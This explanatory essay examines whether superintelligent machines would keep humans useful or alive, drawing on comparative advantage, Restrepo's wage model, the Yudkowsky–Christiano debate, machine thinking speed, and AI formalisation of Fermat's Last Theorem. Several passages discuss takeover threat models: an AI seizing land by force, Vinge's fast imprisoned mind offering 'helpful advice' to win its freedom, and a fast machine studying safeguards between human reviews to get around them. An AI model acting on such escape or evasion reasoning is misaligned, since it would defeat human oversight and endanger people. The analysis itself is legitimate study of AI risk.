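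The simplest deal on Grace's list is to give the ants a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house. Even that deal could fail, because ants clever enough to agree to it might come back the next week and ask for another plate. The householder could reasonably consider that extortion and decide to poison them instead.

Grace herself points out another difference, which makes things worse for people. Ants can do things we can't, and we don't know how to build robots to replace them, whereas AI may eventually do everything people do. A superintelligence could presumably design whatever workers it needed. But she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful. A machine might be able to overpower people years before it could run its power stations without them, and people might still have some niche uses for a while after that.

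### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Even if machines become better than people at every task, people could still be useful, according to the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo published in 1817. Econlib, an economics website, illustrated the theory in May 2026 with a weaver's workshop. The master weaver winds bobbins faster than the apprentice but leaves the winding to the apprentice, because it would take time away from weaving.

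The same reasoning works for a much wider gap. Imagine a machine and a person who can both design things and cook:

| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | What one meal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 designs |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 designs |

The machine is 1,000 times better at designing and 20 times better at cooking. Suppose it can use five meals, perhaps for human customers. It could cook them itself in three minutes, but it could make 50 designs in that time. If the person cooks them in exchange for one design per meal, the machine gives up 5 designs and ends up 45 ahead. The person gets 5 designs for an hour of cooking, in which they could have made only one. Any rate between 0.2 and 10 designs per meal leaves both better off.

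The person can't earn more than 50 designs an hour, though, because above that price the machine would do better to cook for itself. An hour of human work is therefore worth at most three minutes of machine time. If running more machines becomes very cheap, three minutes of machine time will be worth very little, and so will an hour of the cook's work.

### When the land is worth more than the worker

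People also need somewhere to live and grow food. Suppose the cook's plot could hold solar panels and computers that produce 100 designs an hour. Even if the cook worked for nothing, the machine would gain only 50 designs an hour. So if it could take the plot for free, it would gain more by taking it than by any trade. This doesn't contradict Ricardo, whose theory compares trading with not trading and doesn't consider robbery.

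The cook could also lose the land legally. If they rent it, the machine's owner can offer the landlord up to 100 designs an hour, and the cook, who can't pay more than 50, would be outbid and ruined. But if the cook owns the land, they can rent it to the machine's owner and live far better than they did by cooking. A great deal therefore depends on whether people keep their property once machines are powerful.

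The machine would probably lose something by taking the plot by force, since the cook may fight and other machines may become wary of one that robs its neighbours. Suppose it would lose the equivalent of 60 designs an hour by driving the cook out. Its net gain from force would then be 40, so it would prefer to trade as long as the cook's wage was below 10. People can bargain for something here only because they are hard to remove, and their wage falls as removing them gets easier.

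People can also be dangerous employees. A cook who saves the machine 50 designs an hour isn't worth keeping if each hour brings a 1% chance of sabotage that would lose it more than 5,000 designs. People might do better to bargain early, while the machine still needs them, for a tiny share of whatever it later controls. To rely on such a deal, they would need a way to check that the machine meant to keep its promise after it stopped needing them.

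Horses are the usual historical example of workers who lost out in this way. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived. The world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90% fewer. Horses could still pull as well as before, and they always had a comparative advantage in some jobs. But once a horse's work was worth less than its hay, its owner had no commercial reason to keep it. Yudkowsky notes that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist.

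The much smaller fall worldwide shows that a better machine doesn't replace an animal everywhere at once. Horses also never owned the fields they ploughed and had no say in how many foals their owners bred, whereas people have property, votes and armies, at least to begin with. But property didn't protect Native Americans, whom Yudkowsky also mentions. European settlers took most of their land despite trading with them extensively in goods such as furs and deerskins.

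Noah Smith, who now compares life with AI to sleeping next to a tiger, also made the best-known optimistic case from comparative advantage, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He allows one serious exception, which is that AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford fuel or even food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* quotes this passage and objects that Smith is no longer relying on comparative advantage to guarantee people work. That seems right, because he is relying on governments instead, and they could do little if the machines were more powerful than they were.

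### What work is worth once machines can do all of it

Economists have begun to model what happens to wages in such a world. The most discussed model is by Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines will be able to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. Restrepo calls this technology artificial general intelligence (AGI) and distinguishes it from superintelligence.

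Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work probably includes producing food and energy and advancing science. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges, and he suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

He finds that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. This is consistent with Ricardo's argument that each side should specialise, because the number of machines keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. If only people farmed, machines would produce more and more of everything else while the supply of food stayed the same, so at some point it would be worth having machines farm as well.

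From then on, a person's wage depends on how much computing their work saves, just as the cook's hour was worth three minutes of machine time. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing, H is the amount of computing it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the value of one unit of computing. Workers together earn A × H, so their share of all income is H / (Q + H). Because Q keeps growing and H doesn't, that share falls towards zero.

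Restrepo uses the human brain as a measure of computing power. Estimates for one brain run from about 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so eight billion people have roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> between them. He cites an estimate that civilisation could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>, and all human thought would be a negligible fraction of that. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing at about 10<sup>22</sup> in 2025, so on these figures human brains together still had thousands of times more.

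Wages can stay well above zero even if workers' share of income falls close to zero. Restrepo argues that average wages would be higher than in an economy without AI. If some workers moved to a zone where nobody used AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. In an efficient economy, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already produce and earn at least that much outside the zone.

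This argument assumes that the people in the zone wouldn't need any scarce resource that the machines also used. Restrepo says it fails if people and machines have to compete for land or energy. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of both, and that people would in any case earn more from their land and labour combined, because they own the land. As with the cook who has a plot, this works only for people who have land and can keep it.

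People might also keep some supplementary jobs entirely to themselves. Fortune (2026) presented it as the paper's surprise that most human work may survive because it isn't important enough to automate. However, Restrepo explains that these jobs would be safe because so many people would do them for such low pay that replacing them wouldn't be a good use of computing.

The economists and podcast hosts Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin connected the model to the ant comparison in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, asking, "Does the God Machine have an opportunity cost?" If it does, people can be useful by doing the jobs it would rather not spend its computing on. Benzell gave a 70% chance, and Fradkin an 80% chance, that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, assuming that humanity avoids catastrophe. Benzell doubted the argument about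 the zone without AI. It reminded him of the old idea that anyone can walk into the forest and cut wood to make a knife, but a very powerful AI might need the wood first.

Benzell thought that people would be safer if there were something essential that only a human could do. His example was the pidyon haben, a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin could easily imagine a virtual priest, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted. Such work keeps its value because other people want a human to do it. It could therefore support an economy in which people still have money to spend, but it doesn't make people useful to a machine that doesn't share that preference.

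Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would gain. In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, they point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none. Some work is already automated, and going from there to full automation could lower wages. They also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute.

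They expect the change to be slow, because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. They cite an estimate that for many tasks involving computer vision, people will remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. Another reason they give is that some abilities might need enormous amounts of computing. Their evidence is ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score in 2025 was 16%, against 62% for the average person. Newer models have since scored far higher.

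How long people stay useful therefore depends on how cheap machine time becomes. An Econlib article predicts that it will stay fairly expensive, partly because chip components are approaching the size of atoms. The article estimates that density can improve only 140-fold, which is less than the 280-fold fall in the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model between 2022 and 2024. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and density on a flat chip depends on area, so the possible improvement could be closer to 20,000-fold. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computing needed. Thompson and colleagues report that from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Atomic limits are therefore unlikely to protect human wages for long.

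Other models give people a larger role under different assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* assumes that physical tasks, such as moving around and handling objects, need far more computing than mathematics. If these tasks need enough computing, people keep doing them and receive a positive share of income for a long time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing they require. If human tasks can become more complex without limit, people may always have harder work to move on to, and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit, which Korinek and Suh connect to the finite capacity of the brain, machines eventually become able to do every task and wages can collapse.

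All these models describe machines that people own, in markets where everyone respects contracts, so we can't tell from them what a superintelligence acting for itself would do. They do suggest that people could remain useful, in the narrow sense that their work saves some computing, but lose nearly all their bargaining power because a strike would be little threat. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

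### A little sunlight for Earth

If people can't produce enough to support themselves, they may still survive because keeping them alive would take so few resources. Some optimists argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no need to bother with Earth. In a 2024 essay written to answer them, Yudkowsky imagines machines that surround the Sun with solar collectors to catch all its light. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so the machines would lose that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for it. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he has no wish to. He also won't pay you $77 for an Oreo, since he can buy one for less elsewhere.

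Yudkowsky argues that keeping people alive would take some resources, however few, and a mind that gives people no weight has no reason to spend them. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with ants: most people don't keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, though they could do so for very little money. If a superintelligence did want people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies need so little energy. Each runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

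The argument requires at least one superintelligence that always wants more energy. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI to keep working at hard problems, and a company whose AI stopped working and settled for the energy from one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. This is plausible, though it is a prediction about what companies will build.

Several readers replied that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at around $100 million, over a million times the $77. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault chooses the causes he gives to, and that a stranger who asks for $77 still won't get it. They are right about the stranger, but humans wouldn't be a random choice among the things a superintelligence could spend energy on. Humans would have made the superintelligence, they already live here, and they would be asking to keep something they have.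 Arnault's giving also shows that wealth matters a great deal once somebody has even a slight wish to help.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has developed this into the main reply to Yudkowsky. He estimates that humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, even if those creatures could do nothing in return. A superintelligence might need to devote a far smaller share to us. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would delay the machines' industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Christiano argues that the messier a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind, and he finds it strange to feel sure that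 an AI would fall short of even that.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, doubts that slight regard would take a form we'd like. A superintelligence could care about people without keeping them alive on their own terms, and some forms of regard could be worse than death. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on turning them into creatures that understand friendship. A superintelligence that was mildly fond of people might similarly prefer to replace them with something it liked better.

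Delaying its plans by a month for people's sake would also matter little to a superintelligence over billions of years, but one racing a rival for control of the solar system might lose everything by waiting that long. A superintelligence with only slight regard for people would probably not take that risk for them, though it could wait if it had no rivals.

The possibility that an AI would care slightly about people is a good reason to doubt that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but it doesn't show that people would probably survive. Christiano himself puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

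## Calculations: how much faster a machine could think and what that would buy

In his 2016 talk, Harris asked the audience to imagine a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. According to the transcript on DigitalCast, he said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine "should think about a million times faster" than its makers. In a week, he said, it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work.

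The multiplication is right, since a million weeks is about 19,200 years. If anything, it understates the machine's output, because a machine can work all 168 hours of the week and a researcher works perhaps 40. In a week, the machine would do about 80,000 years of full-time research. The doubtful step is Harris's earlier inference from fast circuits to fast thought.

### Where the million comes from

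Figures like this are based on how often a component can act and how fast signals travel. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's 2014 book, which puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the clock rate of a microprocessor at about 2 billion ticks a second, ten million times higher. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while wire or optical fibre carries them at about 200 million metres a second, two million times faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the same two ratios. Both are higher than Harris's figure of a million, which is therefore conservative as a claim about components.

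A machine's two-million-fold advantage in signal speed shrinks in practice because computers are larger than brains. At 100 metres a second, a nerve signal crosses a 15 cm brain in 1.5 milliseconds. A signal in fibre crosses a 100-metre data centre in half a microsecond, which is only 3,000 times faster, and a processor at the far end completes 1,000 clock cycles in that time. To keep the full advantage, a machine would have to fit into a space about the size of a skull.

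### Fast parts and fast thinkers

A simple processor running at 2 billion ticks a second would have parts ten million times faster than neurons, but it would think millions of times more slowly than a person. It does about one operation per tick, whereas the brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, many of them active at the same time. Restrepo uses estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for one brain. The processor would need 58 days to get through one second of brain activity on the low estimate, and 16 years on the high one.

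Engineers get around this by using many processors at once. The speed of the resulting mind depends on how many chips they have, how efficient the program is and how well the work divides between chips. We can't infer any of these from the ratio of 200 to 2 billion.

Harris's machine would need between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second to run one brain's thinking a million times faster. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* estimates the world's AI computing in 2025 at about 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. Even on the low estimate, then, simulating a single member of Harris's research team would have taken all of it. These requirements could be far too high, because a machine doesn't have to imitate a brain and a good program might need many fewer operations. Computing also keeps growing. So a million-fold speed-up isn't impossible, but it doesn't follow from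 the speed of circuits.

Anyone who had that much computing power could also run a million researchers at ordinary speed. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected something in between, with millions of copies of a model each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

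### Ten bits a second

Another approach is to measure how fast people and machines perform, regardless of their hardware. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) does this for people, measuring their output in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist's output is about 10 bits a second.

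People process information slowly even when finger speed doesn't matter. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so a record holder who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in nearly 12 bits a second. Most other activities in the survey require between 5 and 20 bits a second, though recognising an object reaches 30 to 50. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can pass on more than a billion bits a second.

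The figure of 10 bits a second depends on what one counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits a second if one counts sounds and 13 if one counts words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. If they are right, a waiter carrying a full tray across a crowded room is processing far more than 10 bits a second.

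Zheng and Meister's numbers give a second reason not to judge a mind by its components. They estimate that a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second. A whole person, with around 100 billion neurons, transmits about the same amount, and nobody has a good explanation for why.

A large job from 2026 gives a rough figure for machines. In August, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude spent 11 days on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that they produced about six billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is around 6,300 tokens a second in total. If there were 50 copies, each averaged about 125 tokens a second. A token of ordinary English is about three-quarters of a word, so each copy's rate was equivalent to roughly 95 words a second, nearly 50 times the speed of the fast typist. With 25 copies it would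 be about 95 times, and with 100 copies about 24 times. All three figures are within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 and far below a million.

This compares writing speeds, not speeds of thought, and only loosely, since the agents mostly wrote code and mathematics. The agents produced about 460 tokens for every line in the finished proof, so most of their output was presumably reasoning, checking and attempts that led nowhere. A mathematician also thinks a great deal between written lines, and nobody can count that thinking in tokens. If a person needs ten words of thought where a model needs a thousand, a model that writes 50 times faster will take twice as long to reach the answer.

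Zheng and Meister also compare humans to an animal. They expect machines that think at kilobits a second to take over the roads, and advise people to keep off them by then, "just as snails should avoid the highways". A kilobit a second is a hundred times the human rate. That gap would be enough to make the roads deadly for us, but it is a small fraction of the one Harris described.

### Eleven days for Fermat

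Those agents' work is one of the clearest cases of machines finishing intellectual work much sooner than people expected. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising it meant rewriting the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, including the obvious ones that mathematicians leave out. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to do this. He has a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The Claude agents formalised the proof between 7 and 17 August 2026, in 13 million lines.

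Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that during the run, humans sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. According to its timeline, the agents' shared plan on the morning of the fifth day allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur. They finished at about 9:40 that evening. They had also estimated that a result by Kenneth Ribet would take months, but they proved the case they needed within the 11-day run. Their estimates may have come from reading about how long such work takes people.

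Five years is 166 times as long as 11 days, but Claude doesn't necessarily think 166 times faster than Buzzard. Dozens of agents worked through the night, and they built on Lean's library of existing proofs and on files from Buzzard's own project. The agents also needed organisation. In the early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build. It keeps a map of all the statements to prove and how they depend on one another, so that many agents can work on different parts at once.

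A larger project followed in October. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians spread its proof over some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which took 24 days to put the whole proof into Lean, in 43.1 million lines. The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, all of which the team had to resolve.

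Less than two months earlier, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, described an AI system from Tsinghua University that had formalised four theorems on the way to the classification in about seven months. One of the researchers said that a complete check was still a huge distance away. But the system was much faster than people, 15 of whom had once taken six years to formalise just one of those four theorems.

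This kind of work suits machines unusually well. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, without a laboratory or a referee, so an agent can make a mistake and try again at once. Each theorem is a separate job with a definite end. People had found the proofs decades before, so everything the agents needed to know was already in writing. Buzzard says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, though he is impressed by what formalisation can now do. The lack of new mathematics here isn't a limit on what machines can do, because AI has also proved new theorems. But Lean can't show whether a drug works, so a machine would need another way to find out.

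### A very fast dog

Harris said that machines would exceed us "by virtue of speed alone". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had doubted this kind of claim long before. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is more than that. These roughly correspond to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. He thought it might if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

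The example seems right about dogs, but people can pass on what they learn. Twenty thousand years ago, everyone on Earth lived by hunting and gathering. Human brains have changed little since then, but this ability has let people invent farming, writing, calculus and the space rocket. Dogs have produced nothing similar in that time. A very fast human-like mind that kept good notes might therefore get extremely far. There may be thoughts it could never reach, but that is not obvious.

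Human history is also an imperfect guide to Harris's week. Millions and later billions of people did that thinking, and they could test ideas in the world, such as by planting seeds and seeing what came up.

Vinge thought that even a fast human-like mind would be very hard to contain. Imagine, he wrote, that you are shut in your house with only limited contact with your masters, who think a million times more slowly. An hour for them would be 114 years for you. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

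People giving presentations usually speak about 9,600 words an hour. By the same arithmetic, a prisoner who thought a million times faster than a person would wait more than four days for each word. It would have plenty of time to plan but would receive very little new information while it did. That might not matter if it already knew a lot about people, as current AI models do. But if its plan depended on how one particular guard would react, it would have to wait for the guard to find out.

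Speed explains little of the difference between humans and ants. Ants' neurons use the same kind of electrical pulse as ours, and an ant can change direction about as quickly as a person can make a simple decision.

### People as plants

In his 2019 book *Novacene*, James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis, predicted that intelligent machines would see people much as people see plants, a comparison that fits a difference in speed better than ants do. He accepted that electronic signals might in theory give machines a million-fold speed advantage, but thought a 10,000-fold advantage was more likely in practice, which he considered similar to the difference between us and plants. To a machine that fast, a person who took five seconds to cross a room would seem to take about 14 hours.

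People would not necessarily be negligible to a much faster machine. *Temporal Dynamics With and Without a Nervous System*, a paper on plant behaviour, points out that plants are slow only compared with our own lifetimes, and that they solve the same problems of survival that animals do. Plants also matter to us. We would starve without them, farmers arrange their year around them, and foresters plant oaks they won't live to see cut down. Lovelock was optimistic because he expected the machines to need a cool planet as much as we do, and to want living things to help keep it cool.

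Plants lose when people want their land. A logging crew can clear a forest in a week, even if it took centuries to grow, and no tree can react in time. So slowness is a disadvantage in a conflict, though it doesn't determine whether the slow being is useful or whether anyone cares about it.

Even in a conflict, a slow being can defend itself if it prepares. A nettle doesn't have to notice you to sting you. People can set up defences in advance that act at machine speed, such as a switch that cuts the power when a computer tries to do something forbidden. But these defences stay the same while the fast mind studies them. At Lovelock's factor of 10,000, if people reviewed a safeguard every day, a machine would have 27 years of its own time between reviews to look for a way around it.

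### The parts that don't speed up

Suppose that a machine really could think a million times faster. How much sooner it would finish a project depends on how much of the project consists of thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, about computers that can speed up only some parts of a program. If p is the share of the original time that goes on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

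speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Take a ten-year project that consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A million-fold speed-up cuts the nine years to less than five minutes. The experiments still take a year, so the project goes only about ten times faster. Other cases work out as follows:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
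|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 999 times |

If a project is 90% thinking, making the thinking a million times faster instead of 100 times faster raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 to 10 times. So for most practical purposes we need to know how much of the work isn't thinking, not whether Harris was right about the million.

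The law applies to mathematics too. The Tsinghua system ran 4.2 times as fast when it did independent tasks in parallel. If those tasks had then taken no time at all, the work that had to be done in order would have made up about 24% of the original time. The true share is probably lower, since the tasks still took some time. The system's longest chain of statements, each dependent on the one before, had 458 links.

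Amodei's essay contains the best-known list of things that could hold back a very intelligent machine. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and each experiment often depends on the result of the last. Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and institutions, such as the rules for clinical trials, could also slow the machine down. Physical law sets limits that no intelligence can change, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

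Chaos can sharply limit the benefit of extra ability. If small errors in a forecast double every day, a forecaster who measures the starting conditions a million times more accurately can see only 20 days further ahead, because 20 doublings multiply an error by about a million.

### Redesigning the slow steps

Amdahl's formula assumes that the steps of a project stay the same, but a clever machine would look for ways to shorten or skip the slow ones. Amodei expects outside factors to limit what an intelligent machine can do at first, but less and less as it finds ways around them. It might find a way to use cells for a test that used to require live animals, or help build the accelerator that produces the missing data.

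One precedent comes from Vinge, who pointed out that animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A more recent precedent is the formalisation of mathematics. When Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before finding the question that exposed a serious gap. The proof assistant Lean can check a formalised proof without referees. But people spent years building Lean and its library before it could save that time, and a machine would similarly have to do many animal experiments before it could replace them, to find out whether its substitute gave the same answers.

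How far this goes probably varies a lot between fields. Amodei thinks that the big discoveries in biology, such as new ways to edit or read genes, could come at least ten times faster if there were many more talented researchers. His evidence is that people often could have made these discoveries earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is a good argument about past discoveries that came late because nobody had the idea, but it may not apply to ones where the experiments themselves are slow.

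*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but argues that human imperfections and legal constraints will slow progress more than he thinks. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also expect people and organisations to determine how fast progress happens.

Unlike the other limits, these human ones depend on how the machine regards us. The speed of light constrains every machine equally, but a clinical trial delays only a machine that cares about the patients or needs a regulator's permission and a hospital's cooperation. Amodei notes that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". An indifferent machine that no longer needed human help could skip the trials, planning inquiries and consultation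 with neighbours, so it would finish its projects sooner than a machine that took care to protect people.

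## Psychometric studies: can people and machines share one scale of intelligence?

Masayoshi Son has spoken of a machine 10,000 times smarter than a human, and in 2017 he told a mobile-phone industry conference that a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. Neither number makes sense by the standards of psychologists, who have spent more than a century working out what scores on mental tests mean. We can say that one machine works 10,000 times faster than another because we can time them both, but it is harder to say what "10,000 times smarter" means.

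### How psychologists make an IQ score

Early IQ scores were ratios. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by their actual age, and other psychologists later multiplied the result by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. The method fails for adults because people stop getting better at the tests as they grow up. A 40-year-old would need to do as well as a typical 60-year-old to have an IQ of 150, even though a typical 60-year-old does no better than a typical 40-year-old.

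Modern tests compare each person with others of the same age. Before releasing a test, the publisher gives it to a large reference group. For the 2008 edition of the Wechsler test, the best-known IQ test for adults, this group was 2,200 Americans. The publisher then converts the number of correct answers into a score with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15:

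IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is how many standard deviations a person scores above or below the average for their age. The publisher also fits the scores to a bell curve, so a person who does better than 84% of their age group gets about 115, and one who does better than 98% gets about 130. An IQ therefore describes a person's position among other people rather than an absolute amount of ability.

For an IQ of 10,000, the formula gives

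z = (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660

On a bell curve, the most intelligent of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of about 195. We would expect to find one person at 660 standard deviations only in a population whose size has more than 94,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. No reference group could include such a person, so nobody can say which answers would earn that score. The Wechsler test stops at 160, which is higher than anyone in a group of 2,200 is likely to reach. A machine that got every question right would score 160, even if it could do much more.

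### What "10,000 times smarter" would require

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by what we can do with their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was one second ahead or ten minutes. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences are equal amounts, but zero is arbitrary. Warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming it from 20 to 30, but a room at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as one at 10. In Fahrenheit the two rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, which means none of the thing being measured, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

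Psychologists usually treat IQ as an interval scale. Even that is debatable, because test publishers choose to fit scores to a bell curve, so we can't be sure that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. IQ is certainly not a ratio scale, because a score of zero would be six and two-thirds standard deviations below the mean, not a complete absence of intelligence.

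Multiplying an IQ is meaningless because the scale has no true zero, so the result depends on the convention used to report the score. The average person has an IQ of 100, so a machine 10,000 times smarter would have an IQ of a million. But psychologists also report the same results as z-scores, on which the average person scores zero. Ten thousand times zero is zero, so on that scale the same machine would be exactly average.

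Some related quantities do have a true zero, such as the number of neurons in a brain or the number of problems someone solves in an hour. Son could mean one of these, but he would have to say which. A machine that solves 10,000 times as many crossword clues in an hour as a person isn't necessarily 10,000 times better at anything else.

### Giving machines human tests

A more modest claim is that a machine has an IQ of, say, 130, a score that some people get. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) argues that even this is a mistake. It compares giving a machine an IQ score to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

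The argument starts from how psychologists build a test. They write questions for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and try them on a sample of it. They check whether the answers go together in the way their theory predicts, drop the questions that don't fit, and repeat the check on new people. This work doesn't automatically carry over to a different kind of test-taker. If sixth-graders sat a university maths exam, for example, differences in their scores might mostly reflect who was best at secretly looking up answers on a phone.

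To state the problem exactly, Sühr and colleagues use a simple model of how someone answers one question:

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

X<sub>i</sub> is the score on question i, and ξ is the trait that the psychologist wants to measure but can't observe directly. λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the trait affects the answer, α<sub>i</sub> is a baseline that doesn't depend on the trait, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. A test has measurement invariance for a group g if

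F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores and y is any level of the trait. In words, if we already know how much of the trait someone has, learning which group they belong to doesn't help us predict their answers.

Suppose a test of reasoning includes multiplying three-digit numbers in your head. People who reason well tend to be better at this, so for people λ is fairly high. A program with a built-in calculator gets every answer right however badly it reasons, so for such programs λ is zero, and we can't infer anything about their reasoning from a perfect score.

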